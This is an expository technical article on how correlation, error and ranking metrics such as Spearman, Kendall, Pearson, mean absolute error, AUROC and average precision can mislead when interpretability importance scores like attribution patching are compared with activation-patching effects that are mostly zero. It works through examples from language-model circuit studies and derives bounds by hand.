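# Statistical Pitfalls in Scoring Interpretability Methods When Most True Causal Effects Are Zero

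## Importance scores, measured effects and the different kinds of zero

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it produces importance scores, which are meant to show how much each part of a network contributes to some behaviour. To check a score, researchers alter the corresponding part, run the network again, and compare the change in output with the score. In language models, altering a single part usually changes the output very little or not at all. The scores are therefore compared with thousands of effects at or near zero and a handful of large ones, and the usual measures of agreement can mislead on such data.

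### One prompt about a gift

A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the recipient and therefore the indirect object. Before choosing a word, the model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, so it is positive when the right name scores higher. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

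GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head carries information from earlier words to later ones, and the numbers it outputs on a given text are its activation. A component is any part of a network that can receive a score, such as a head, a single neuron, a connection between parts (an edge) or a learned feature. Learned features are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the activations.

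Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation, one head at a time, with the activation it produced on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. They let the change affect the output only directly, not through other heads. The logit difference dropped sharply when they did this to any of three heads, and rose for either of two others, which normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The remaining heads had little effect. The team then traced backwards from these five heads to assemble a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the task. To test the circuit's faithfulness, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages and measured how much of the behaviour remained.

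The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads, or 18% (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues instead count each head separately at each word position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total. So how rare important components are depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the network.

### The measured effect and its cheap estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the two quantities at issue in a line each. Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference, a the component's activation on the original prompt, and d the change that turns it into the replacement activation. The true effect is

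M(a + d) − M(a).

Activation patching measures the true effect by making the replacement and rerunning the rest of the model. "True" means true for that replacement, since a different d can give a different effect.

Every component needs its own run, on every prompt. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It uses the gradient of M, the slope of the output measure as the activation begins to change, and extends that slope in a straight line:

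estimate = ∇M(a) · d.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients, give the estimate for all components at once.

The straight-line estimate is exact only if M does not bend between a and a + d. Two toy functions, with a = 0 and d = 1, show how it can give a false zero or miss a true one (own arithmetic). If M(x) = x², the true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. If M(x) = x(1 − x), the output rises and returns to its starting value, so the true effect is 0, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1. Kramár and colleagues found false zeros in real models and traced them to two causes. An attention head may already attend so strongly to one word that small changes make no difference, although the full replacement would. Or a component's direct influence on the output may nearly cancel its influence through later layers, so that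 a small error in the gradient removes most of the estimate.

Averaging over prompts creates another mismatch. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the estimated effects on each prompt. A component that raises M by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a contribution of 0 and an estimate of 1, even if the gradient gives the correct effect on every prompt (own arithmetic). They chose this estimate so that effects with opposite signs would not cancel and hide a component that matters.

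### How few components carry a task

Some circuits found in the past year are very small. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia-1b makes a verb agree with its subject ("the key to the cabinet is", "the keys to the cabinet are") to 18 neurons and one attention head. The 18 neurons are about one in 6,000 of those in the layers and word positions they considered. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in its activations from the sentence with the other subject moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's verb. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on the same kind of task.

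Neither figure is a count of non-zero effects. Yao and colleagues pruned by hand, dropped neurons whose removal made a negligible difference, and point out that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. Circuit size also depends on how the model was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. One complete circuit, for closing a quotation in computer code, had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Across their tasks, circuits in ordinary models of similar ability were roughly 16 times as large as those in the sparse models.

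Measurements of single components are more relevant here. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching one head at a time had little or no effect for most heads and a large effect for a handful in the middle layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined how a four-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses between sooner and later rewards. When whole attention and neuron blocks were patched, four of them accounted for most of the effect. Gradient scores on the same prompts had a tail reaching about 1.2, while the middle half lay within 0.0003 of zero.

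The same team also scored individual heads and neurons on a different set of prompts. Most scores were again close to zero, but this time no component held more than about 1% of the total, and the team describes the circuit as highly diffuse. Mostly near-zero scores can therefore occur with either a few dominant components or many weak ones. When there are many weak ones, no natural threshold separates important components from unimportant ones.

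### Four kinds of zero

A zero in a table of effects can arise in four ways, which differ in what they imply about the component and in whether a gradient estimate will also be zero.

*The activation does not change.* If d = 0, the true effect is M(a) − M(a), which is zero whatever M is. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used this to check its patching code, and patching nothing reproduced the unpatched probability exactly. Such zeros are common when the two prompts differ in one word. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" both begin with "The", so a model that processes text from left to right has identical activations at that word in both. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by d, so it also returns exactly zero, and the component becomes a shared zero. This agreement is automatic, so it is not evidence that the method predicts effects well. To find neurons, Yao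 and colleagues used a related score that multiplies the gradient by the activation itself. Such a score can be far from zero even when d is zero.

*The activation changes but the output does not.* Sometimes the architecture guarantees this. A head in the last layer, acting at the word "store", cannot influence a prediction made at the end of the sentence, because no later layer carries its output there. The gradient is then exactly zero too. More often the component does reach the output, but the change makes no difference. Yao and colleagues split the 256-dimensional output of their key attention head into one direction that carried grammatical number and the other 255. Swapping the single direction reversed the model's preference, from +3.48 to −1.50. Swapping the other 255 moved it only to +3.71, which is close to no effect but not exactly zero. A gradient estimate would not necessarily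 give the same small number.

Redundancy produces zeros of this sort that are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do not normally supply the recipient's name but take over when the usual heads are knocked out. Patching a backup head by itself in the intact model has little effect. That near-zero result is correct for the intervention, but it doesn't measure what the head can do when the usual heads are missing.

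*The effect lies below the measurement noise.* Some of this noise comes from rounding, since language models often run in the 16-bit number formats fp16 and bf16. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured tiny disturbances to a model's output in these formats and found that about half came out as exactly zero, because they were smaller than one rounding step. A real patching effect that small would be measured as zero too. Noise can also produce a nonzero measurement when the true effect is zero. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing only how many texts a Gemma model processed at once shifted its bf16 activations by a median of about 0.5%, so two runs on the same input need not give d = 0.

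Rounding in the reference effects can affect how good a method looks. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) improved gradient estimates by measuring a small sample of components exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, depending on the task. When they recomputed the final step of the reference effects in 64-bit precision, the same estimates reduced the average error by 10% to 23%.

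Variation between prompts also adds noise. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 160 pairs of prompts by patching the running total of all layers' outputs at the last token. Every confidence interval for layers 0 to 19 included zero. The researchers call these layers causally silent, but the intervals show only that any effect was too small to distinguish from zero with 160 pairs.

*A threshold sets the value to zero.* To trace how Llama answers questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept a neuron only if its score was at least 0.005 of the total they were explaining, the summed logits of the five most likely next words. This removes neurons that scored just below the threshold along with those that scored zero. As written, the rule also removes every neuron with a negative score, however large its magnitude, and in the IOI circuit it would have removed the two heads that make the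 correct name less likely. The rule applies to a method's scores, but researchers can also apply a threshold to measured effects when they need a yes-or-no label for each component. The number of "unimportant" components then depends on the threshold they choose.

### Measures of agreement

The choice of statistic for comparing importance scores with measured effects can matter a great deal. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B and obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.98 but a Spearman correlation of 0.60 from the same numbers.

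In the definitions below, x is a component's true effect, y is the method's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The last five measures require labeling each component as important or unimportant.

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]; 1 when all points lie on one rising line |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks; tied components all get the average rank of their group, the mid-rank |
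| Kendall correlation | (pairs that x and y put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite order) ÷ all pairs; some versions adjust the divisor for ties |
| Mean absolute error | average distance between x and y, ignoring sign |
| Precision | share of the selected components that are important |
| Recall | share of the important components that are among those selected |
| Precision at k | precision when the selection is the k highest-scored components |
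| Average precision (AP) | Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth cut-off |
| AUROC | probability that a random important component scores above a random unimportant one, with a tie counting half |

AP follows the formula used by *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. It is computed by moving down the ranking and recording the precision each time recall rises, which happens only when an important component appears. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of unimportant components selected by mistake as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient.

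Mean absolute error is the only measure in the table that requires scores in the same units as the effects. Zhang and colleagues use it as their main measure and also report the recall of the ten largest effects. Dividing each error by the size of its own effect would give a relative error, but this is undefined when the effect is zero. Zhang and Wang have a similar problem with a reliability score that divides by the estimate, so they use absolute error for near-zero cases.

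Researchers also have to choose whether to rank components by signed effect or by absolute size. A head with a large negative effect on the right answer falls at the bottom of a signed ranking but near the top of a ranking by size. Kramár and colleagues rank by size, which suits finding which components matter at all.

### Two methods and 1,000 components

An invented network of 1,000 components shows how these measures differ. Ten components have non-zero true effects and the other 990 have effects of exactly zero, so the zero share p is 0.99. Method A ranks 20 unimportant components first, then all ten important ones, then the remaining 970 unimportant ones. Method B ranks nine important components first and the tenth last, below all 990 unimportant ones.

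Suppose a researcher works down each list with activation patching. On Method A's list, the first 20 runs find nothing, and the next ten find all ten components. On Method B's list, the first nine runs find nine components, but the tenth isn't found until run 1,000. A researcher who must find every component would want A's list, while one with time for only ten runs would want B's.

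## Theory: correlation and average error with many ties at zero

Rank correlation makes both methods look almost useless. Suppose each method puts the important components it finds in the right order, and the one Method B misses is the weakest of the ten. Kendall's tau-b is 0.135 for Method A and 0.113 for Method B, and Spearman's correlation is 0.165 for A and 0.138 for B. Because the other 990 components are tied at zero, even a perfect method, with all ten important components first and in the right order, would get only 0.141 on tau-b and 0.172 on Spearman (own arithmetic).

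### How the coefficients handle ties

Let C be the number of pairs that the true effects and the scores put in the same order (concordant pairs) and D the number they put in opposite orders (discordant pairs). A pair that ties in either list counts towards neither. Let N = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of all pairs among n components, and Tx and Ty the numbers of pairs that tie in the true effects and in the scores. The two common versions of Kendall's coefficient are

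tau-a = (C − D) ÷ N

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √[(N − Tx)(N − Ty)].

Ties in the true effects can keep rank correlations below 1 even when a method makes no ordering mistakes. Suppose four components have true effects 5, 2, 0 and 0, and a method scores them 9, 4, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six pairs are concordant, and the sixth is tied in the true effects. Tau-a is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which are 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.5 for the true effects (using mid-ranks for the tie) and 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the scores. It equals 0.95 (own arithmetic).

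Users usually get whichever version their software provides. The Python library SciPy computes tau-b by default and does not offer tau-a separately. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the mid-rank formula for Spearman and points to R's standard *cor* function to compute it.

Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, trace the two versions of Kendall's coefficient to different purposes. Tau-a measures the accuracy of an observer against a true ranking without ties. If the observer cannot separate two items, the pair stays in the divisor, because a better observer would have separated them. Tau-b measures the agreement between two observers when the true order is unknown, and it removes tied pairs from the divisor. Patching data fit neither purpose, because they have a true ranking in which most items are truly equal. Urbano and Marrero leave this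 case for future work, but they suggest that an observer who orders two truly equal items should lose credit for it.

### The ceiling on a perfect ordering

Suppose a share p of the true effects is exactly zero and the method's scores have no ties. In a large network, about p² of all pairs then tie in the true effects. A short proof in *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023) gives the limit for tau-a. Concordant, discordant and tied pairs add up to N, so C − D cannot exceed N minus the number of tied pairs, and tau-a cannot exceed 1 − p². A perfect ordering reaches that limit. Tau-b divides by √(1 − p²) as well, so its ceiling is

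(1 − p²) ÷ √(1 − p²) = √(1 − p²).

For Spearman, start with the ranks 1 to n. Their squared distances from the average rank add up to (n³ − n)/12. Giving t tied components their mid-rank lowers this sum by (t³ − t)/12. In a perfect ordering, the scores place the t zero-effect components at t consecutive ranks, and the average of those ranks is exactly the mid-rank. The covariance of the two sets of ranks therefore equals the variance of the true effects' ranks, and the correlation reduces to the square root of a ratio of variances:

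√[1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n)] ≈ √(1 − p³).

At p = 0.9 the ceilings are 0.52 for Spearman and 0.44 for tau-b. At p = 0.99 they are 0.17 and 0.14 (own arithmetic). The derivation assumes only that the zeros are adjacent in the ranking, so the ceilings are the same for absolute effects, where the zeros come last, and signed effects, where they fall in the middle.

General formulas in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) give the same ceilings. In them, Kendall's coefficient depends on the probability that two random draws are equal, and Spearman's depends on the probability that three are. With a single spike at zero, these probabilities are p² and p³. Pohle and colleagues point out that tau-b and the mid-rank Spearman reduce the problem of ties but do not eliminate it.

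A low value on this scale can still be strong evidence of a relationship. Pohle and colleagues show that if scores and effects are independent, the mid-rank Spearman has a standard deviation of about 1/√n in large samples, with or without ties. For 1,000 components the standard deviation is about 0.032, so the ceiling of 0.17 is more than five standard deviations above zero (own arithmetic).

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, proves that for a family of coefficients that includes tau-b, a value of 1 requires the two lists to have the same tied groups. The ceiling is a fair penalty if a method should reproduce the ties, since ranking one zero-effect component above another is then a mistake. But importance scores are magnitudes, so 0.000001 is a good estimate of a true effect of zero, and ranking ignores how small that error is.

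The penalty is also easy to avoid by rounding low scores to zero. For the perfect ordering of 1,000 components with ten important ones, rounding the lowest 900 scores to exactly zero raises tau-b from 0.14 to 0.32, and rounding the lowest 990 raises it to 1 (own arithmetic). Two methods that order the components equally well can therefore get very different correlations because one of them rounds or applies a threshold.

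### Attainable ranges in the statistical literature

Insurance claims and rainfall records have the same shape as patching effects, with many exact zeros and a spread of positive values. Statisticians call such data zero-inflated. Pimentel, Niewiadomska-Bugaj and Wang (2015), in *Association of zero-inflated continuous variables*, reported that the classical estimator of Kendall's coefficient becomes biased on these data, and proposed one with less bias. The formula behind it splits the coefficient according to which values are zero:

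τ = p₁₁²τ₁₁ + 2(p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀) + 2p₁₁[p₁₀(1 − 2a) + p₀₁(1 − 2b)].

Here p₁₁ is the share of items positive in both variables, p₁₀ the share positive only in x, p₀₁ the share positive only in y, and p₀₀ the share zero in both. τ₁₁ is Kendall's coefficient among the items positive in both. The letter a stands for the probability that an item positive only in x has a larger x than an item positive in both, and b is the corresponding probability for y.

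Denuit and Mesfioui (2017), in *Bounds on Kendall's tau for zero-inflated continuous variables*, showed that this coefficient can be at most 1 − m², where m is the larger of the two zero shares. In their example of 2,167 Danish fires, the coefficient between insured losses of contents and losses of profits was 0.26. That is just over half the maximum of 0.49, so the association is stronger than 0.26 alone suggests.

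In *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in a formula for Spearman's coefficient from Pimentel's 2009 dissertation. The mistake had carried over into bounds that other researchers published in 2022. Spearman's coefficient compares an item's x with the x of a second item, and its y with the y of a third. The 2009 formula overlooked that the second item's y and the third item's x can be zero, which affects the distribution of the values being compared. The corrected maximum for the coefficient is 1 − m³.

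The formula for this maximum has no square root because it applies to Spearman without the tie correction, which multiplies the covariance of the ranks by a fixed constant instead of dividing by their actual spread. If two lists are identical and 90% zeros, the mid-rank Spearman is 1 and the uncorrected version is 0.271. Arends and colleagues give the example of midday rainfall at two Dutch weather stations, where 88.4% and 86.8% of the readings were zero. The uncorrected coefficient was 0.183, against a maximum of 0.309. The mid-rank version would be about 0.56 (my calculation). Before applying either maximum to a paper's Spearman coefficient, a reader needs to know which version the software computed.

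The attainable range can also be asymmetric around zero. For non-negative variables whose zero shares add up to more than 1, the minimum of the uncorrected Spearman coefficient is −3 times the product of the two non-zero shares. With 90% zeros in both lists, the range runs from −0.03 to 0.271. The minimum is so close to zero because few items are positive in either list, which leaves little room for the lists to disagree. A small coefficient can still reflect a weak association, however. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.0031 between motor and home insurance claims for 40,284 Spanish customers, which is tiny even relative to its maximum of 0.17.

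All these ranges assume exact zeros. If measurement noise turns the zeros into tiny positive and negative numbers, the ties disappear and the formal maximum goes back to 1, but no method can predict the order of the noise. A method that gets everything else right would average 1 − p² on Kendall and 1 − p³ on Spearman, or 0.02 and 0.03 at p = 0.99 (own arithmetic). These averages are lower than the ceilings with exact zeros, and dividing by the attainable maximum no longer helps because that maximum is formally 1.

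### Agreement that comes only from shared zeros

Ties can also raise a correlation. This can happen when the true effects and the scores are zero on exactly the same components, even if the scores are unrelated to the effects on the remaining components. Attribution patching can come close to this case when most activations are the same on both prompts.

Use absolute values, so that every non-zero value lies above every zero. A pair made of one zero and one non-zero component is then always concordant, and such pairs make up 2p(1 − p) of the total. Pairs of two non-zero components cancel out on average, and pairs of two zeros tie in both lists. So

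tau-b = 2p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p²) = 2p ÷ (1 + p).

For Spearman, express ranks as fractions from 0 to 1. The zeros have a mid-rank of p/2, and the non-zero components average (1 + p)/2, exactly one half higher. The gap between the two groups contributes p(1 − p)/4 to the covariance, and the unrelated order within the non-zero group adds nothing. The variance of each list's ranks is (1 − p³)/12. Dividing gives

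Spearman = 3p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p³) = 3p ÷ (1 + p + p²).

The table sets these values beside the ceilings for a perfect ordering without tied scores (own arithmetic).

| Zero share p | Perfect order, no tied scores: Spearman | Perfect order, no tied scores: tau-b | Same zeros, unrelated elsewhere: Spearman | Same zeros, unrelated elsewhere: tau-b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
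| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.996 | 0.947 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99997 | 0.995 |

At p = 0.9, a method that identifies the non-zero components but ranks them at random gets a Spearman correlation of 0.996, while a method that orders every component correctly gets 0.52. Even if the first method reversed the true order of the non-zero components, it would get 0.993 on Spearman and 0.89 on tau-b (own arithmetic).

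Identifying which components have nonzero effects is some evidence that a method works, unless the zeros are automatic. In that case, the correlation mostly depends on how many components are unchanged between the two prompts.

### Signed and absolute values

With signed values the inflation can disappear. Suppose half of the non-zero effects are positive and half negative, the same holds for the scores, and the two sets of signs are unrelated. The zeros then sit in the middle of both rankings, and the non-zero components have the same average rank as the zeros. A pair with one zero and one non-zero component is equally likely to be concordant or discordant. Spearman and tau-b both average zero, however large p is.

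The inflation depends on the balance of signs. If a share f of the non-zero effects and a share g of the non-zero scores are positive, the inflated value is multiplied by (2f − 1)(2g − 1). With 70% positive in both lists and p = 0.9, Spearman falls from 0.996 to 0.16. With all values positive, the factor is 1 and the full inflation remains (own arithmetic). Spearman is also inflated, to 0.999 at p = 0.9, if the scores get every sign right but the magnitudes are unrelated. In that case, though, the method has predicted the direction of each effect.

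So the same scores and effects can give a Spearman correlation near 0 when signs are kept and near 1 when absolute values are used. Reporting both correlations takes little extra work and makes the problem visible.

### Breaking ties arbitrarily

Some programs rank by sorting and give tied items different ranks. Urbano and Marrero show how much this can matter with an example of six items, three of which tie in one ranking. Depending on how those three are ordered, the Kendall coefficient ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The average over all six possible orders is 0.4, which equals tau-a.

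Breaking ties by position in the file can inflate rank correlations, and this error doesn't average out as it does with random tie-breaking. If a program leaves tied components in their original order, such as from the first layer to the last, the zeros end up in the same order in both lists and every pair of zeros counts as concordant. If important components are scattered at random through the file, a method that outputs zero for every component then gets Kendall and Spearman coefficients that both average p², which is 0.98 at p = 0.99 (own arithmetic). With ties handled properly, its tau-a is 0 and its tau-b is undefined because the divisor is zero.

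Vigna calls arbitrary tie-breaking unacceptable when large groups of items have the same score. In a graph of about four million English Wikipedia pages, 99.95% of pages had the same number of incoming links as some other page, and more than half a million had exactly one incoming link. Patching data can have even more ties, with nearly all components in a single tied group.

### Pearson correlation and mean absolute error

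Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so ties in the scores do not limit how high it can go. However, a single large effect can decide the result. Suppose one true effect is 10, nine are 0.5 and 990 are zero. A method that scores the component with the largest effect 10 and all others zero misses nine of the ten important components but still gets a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

The reason is that Pearson works with squares. When most values are zero, both averages are close to zero, and a method that is exactly right on some components and zero on the rest gets a correlation of roughly

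√(sum of squared effects it found ÷ sum of all squared effects).

Here that is √(100/102.25), or 0.989. A method that finds the nine smaller effects and misses the largest gets only 0.14 (own arithmetic). Pohle and colleagues list this sensitivity to outliers among the known faults of Pearson's correlation, along with the fact that transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms, changes the coefficient.

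For the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, attribution patching scored much higher on Pearson correlation than on Spearman correlation. We would expect this gap if the method gets a few large effects right but ranks the many small ones poorly, though other patterns could also produce it.

Mean absolute error has a different flaw, which is that it can favor predicting zero everywhere. If more than half of the true effects are zero, zero is the constant prediction with the lowest mean absolute error, because the median minimizes this measure. In the example, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 14.5/1,000, or 0.0145. A method that estimates all ten important effects exactly but gives the other 990 components small positive scores averaging 0.02 has a higher error, 0.0198. Mean squared error ranks this method above predicting zero everywhere, since squaring makes the small scores negligible, but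 it shares Pearson correlation's dependence on the largest effects.

The table compares four methods on these data (own calculations). The third method's small scores are all different and range from 0 to 0.04.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-b | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest effect exact, zero elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.0045 |
| Nine smaller effects exact, zero elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0100 |
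| All ten effects exact, small scores elsewhere | 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.0198 |
| Zero everywhere | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.0145 |

Most researchers would want the third method, which finds every important component and makes only small errors. Yet it has the worst mean absolute error in the table and the lowest rank correlations among the methods for which they are defined. Its Spearman correlation is lower than that of a method that found only one in ten of the important components.

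A simple safeguard is to divide a method's mean absolute error by that of the all-zero prediction. A ratio above 1 means the method did worse than predicting zero for every effect. Zhang and colleagues measured error reductions on Gemma-2-9B by comparing two estimators only with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the all-zero prediction.

### What the proposed remedies fix

**Dropping ties or rescaling.** Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (C − D) ÷ (C + D), removes the ceiling most directly because it ignores every pair that ties in either list. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that gamma can reach 1 despite ties, while tau-b generally cannot. When the scores have no ties, dividing tau-a or tau-b by its attainable maximum gives the same number as gamma. On the 1,000 components from the start of this section, the perfect method scores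 1, Method A 0.96 and Method B 0.80 (own arithmetic). These values are easier to compare across tasks with different shares of zero effects. However, Method A still ranks above Method B, so a researcher with time for only ten patching runs would still pick the wrong method.

Gamma does not correct for shared zeros. In the shared-zero example, it equals 2p/(1 + p), the same as tau-b. It also does not penalize a method that misses components by scoring them as zero. The method that finds only the largest effect has no discordant pairs, so its gamma is 1.

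**Zero-inflated estimators.** The methods of Pimentel and colleagues and their successors estimate a population's correlation from a sample, such as some of an insurer's customers. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan, 2022) extends the approach to counts, where positive values can also tie. In its simulations, tau-b estimated the population coefficient so poorly that the results table omits it. This doesn't count against tau-b as an index of agreement, because tau-b has a smaller divisor and so measures a different quantity. When researchers have measured every component of a network, there is often no larger population to estimate, so they don't need a less biased estimator.

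The formula is more useful for seeing what a correlation consists of. If the scores have no exact zeros and the effects are absolute values, it simplifies to

tau-a = (1 − p)²τ₊ + 2p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1),

where τ₊ is Kendall's coefficient among the components with non-zero effects (own arithmetic). At p = 0.99, the weight on τ₊ is 0.0001 and the weight on the AUROC term is 0.0198. About 99.5% of the attainable value therefore depends on separating zero from non-zero effects, and almost none on ordering the important components.

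**Weighting the top of the ranking.** Vigna modifies tau-b so that pairs near the top count more. In the recommended version, a pair of items at ranks i and j has weight 1/i + 1/j. The index is calculated once with each list's ranks, and the two results are averaged. On the 1,000 components, the perfect ordering scores 0.63, Method B 0.60 and Method A 0.40 (own arithmetic). The maximum is much higher than tau-b's 0.14, and Method B now scores higher than Method A, which is the right result for someone who will check only the top of the list.

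Vigna tested the weighted index on rankings of Wikipedia pages. Ranking by number of incoming links and by PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, gave nearly the same top pages, but the unweighted coefficient was only 0.75. It was 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links, so disagreement about these pages lowered the overall value. The weighted index was 0.95. Weighting also reduced the correlation between two measures of how central a page is from 0.92 to 0.28, one of which ranked obscure pages at the top, such as an Iranian rural district and a remix album.

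The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with rank. Vigna found that logarithmically decreasing weights gave nearly the same values as no weighting, while weights that fell with the square of the rank gave values close to 1 for every sensible pair of rankings. Shared zeros also remain a problem. If the two lists share 990 zeros and the order of the other ten items is unrelated, the recommended version still averages 0.99 (own arithmetic).

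SciPy includes the index but gives no p-value for it, because nobody knows its distribution for unrelated lists. By default, SciPy treats the largest values as the most important. If the effects are signed, a component with a large negative effect would get almost no weight, so researchers who care about both directions should use absolute values.

*Weighting by Tying* (2023) achieves a similar goal by treating differences in unimportant parts of the ranking as partial ties. It warns that these artificial ties differ from real ties in the data and arguably need separate treatment. With patching effects, nearly all pairs are real ties.

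*Ties Matter* (2023), which compares automatic quality metrics with human ratings, treats each pair of items as a prediction with three possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Overall accuracy would be misleading for patching effects because 98% of the pairs among the 1,000 components tie, so a method that outputs only zeros would be 98% accurate. But the paper also calculates precision and recall separately for ties and for ordered pairs. The all-zero method's recall is 1 for ties and 0 for ordered pairs.

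Researchers can make the same split by component, using three measures. The first, such as AUROC or average precision, measures how well the scores separate non-zero from zero effects. The second measures how well the scores match the order or size of the non-zero effects, and the third is the average error on the true zeros. In the table of four methods, the third method would get perfect scores for detection and magnitude, and an error of 0.02 on the zeros. The shared-zero method would get a perfect score for detection and about zero for order.

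The drawback of the second measure is that it uses few components. Ten important components give only 45 pairs to order, and unrelated scores would produce Kendall coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.25 (own arithmetic). A coefficient of 0.4 among ten components is therefore weak evidence that a method can rank them, even if the network has a million others.

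## Theory: ROC, precision-recall and top-k scores when important components are rare

AUROC and average precision (AP) both measure how well a method separates important components from the rest, but one method can have a higher AUROC and a lower AP than another. In the invented network of 1,000 components, Method A ranks 20 unimportant components above all ten important ones, while Method B ranks nine important components first and the tenth last. Method A has the higher AUROC but the lower AP.

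### Scoring Methods A and B

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one important and one unimportant component in which the important one ranks higher. With ten important and 990 unimportant components, there are 9,900 such pairs. Method A ranks 20 unimportant components above all ten important ones, so 200 pairs are in the wrong order and its AUROC is 1 − 200/9,900, or 0.98. Method B ranks nine important components first and the tenth last, so 990 pairs are in the wrong order and its AUROC is 1 − 990/9,900, or 0.90.

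AP averages the precision at the rank of each important component. Method A's first important component is at rank 21, where precision is 1/21. Its second is at rank 22, where precision is 2/22, and so on up to 10/30 at rank 30, so its AP is 0.21. Method B has a precision of 1 at each of its first nine important components and 10/1,000 at the last, so its AP is 0.90.

| Measure (own arithmetic) | Method A | Method B |
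| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| AP | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Precision at 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Precision at 30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Recall at 30 | 1 | 0.9 |

Method A suits a researcher who will check the top thirty components with activation patching, but a researcher who will accept the top ten without checking them is better off with Method B. Method B has the higher precision at every k up to 28 and Method A has the higher precision from k = 30, so the choice of k can decide the comparison.

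AUROC is easier to judge when converted to a count. Multiplying 1 − AUROC by the number of unimportant components gives the average number of unimportant components ranked above an important one. This average is 20 for Method A and 99 for Method B, although under Method B nine of the ten important components have no unimportant ones above them and the tenth has 990. In a network with a million unimportant components, an AUROC of 0.999 means that an average of 1,000 of them rank above each important one (own arithmetic).

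### Spearman as a rescaled AUROC

When each component is labeled only as important or unimportant, Spearman's correlation contains the same information as AUROC. Let q be the share of important components, suppose the scores have no ties, and express ranks as fractions from 0 to 1.

In the true ranking, each group gets its mid-rank, and the important group's mid-rank is exactly one half higher. The variance of the true ranks is therefore q(1 − q)/4. In the method's ranking, the average rank of the important components exceeds that of the unimportant ones by AUROC − 1/2. The covariance is the product of the two gaps and q(1 − q), or q(1 − q)(AUROC − 1/2)/2. The variance of the score ranks is 1/12. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

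Spearman = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √[3q(1 − q)].

On any one task, q is the same for every method, so Spearman correlation ranks methods in the same order as AUROC. For a given AUROC, though, the correlation moves closer to zero as important components get rarer. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.83 when half the components are important, 0.50 at 10%, 0.17 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1% (own arithmetic). So when the true labels are yes-or-no, a low Spearman correlation alongside a high AUROC is not independent evidence against the method.

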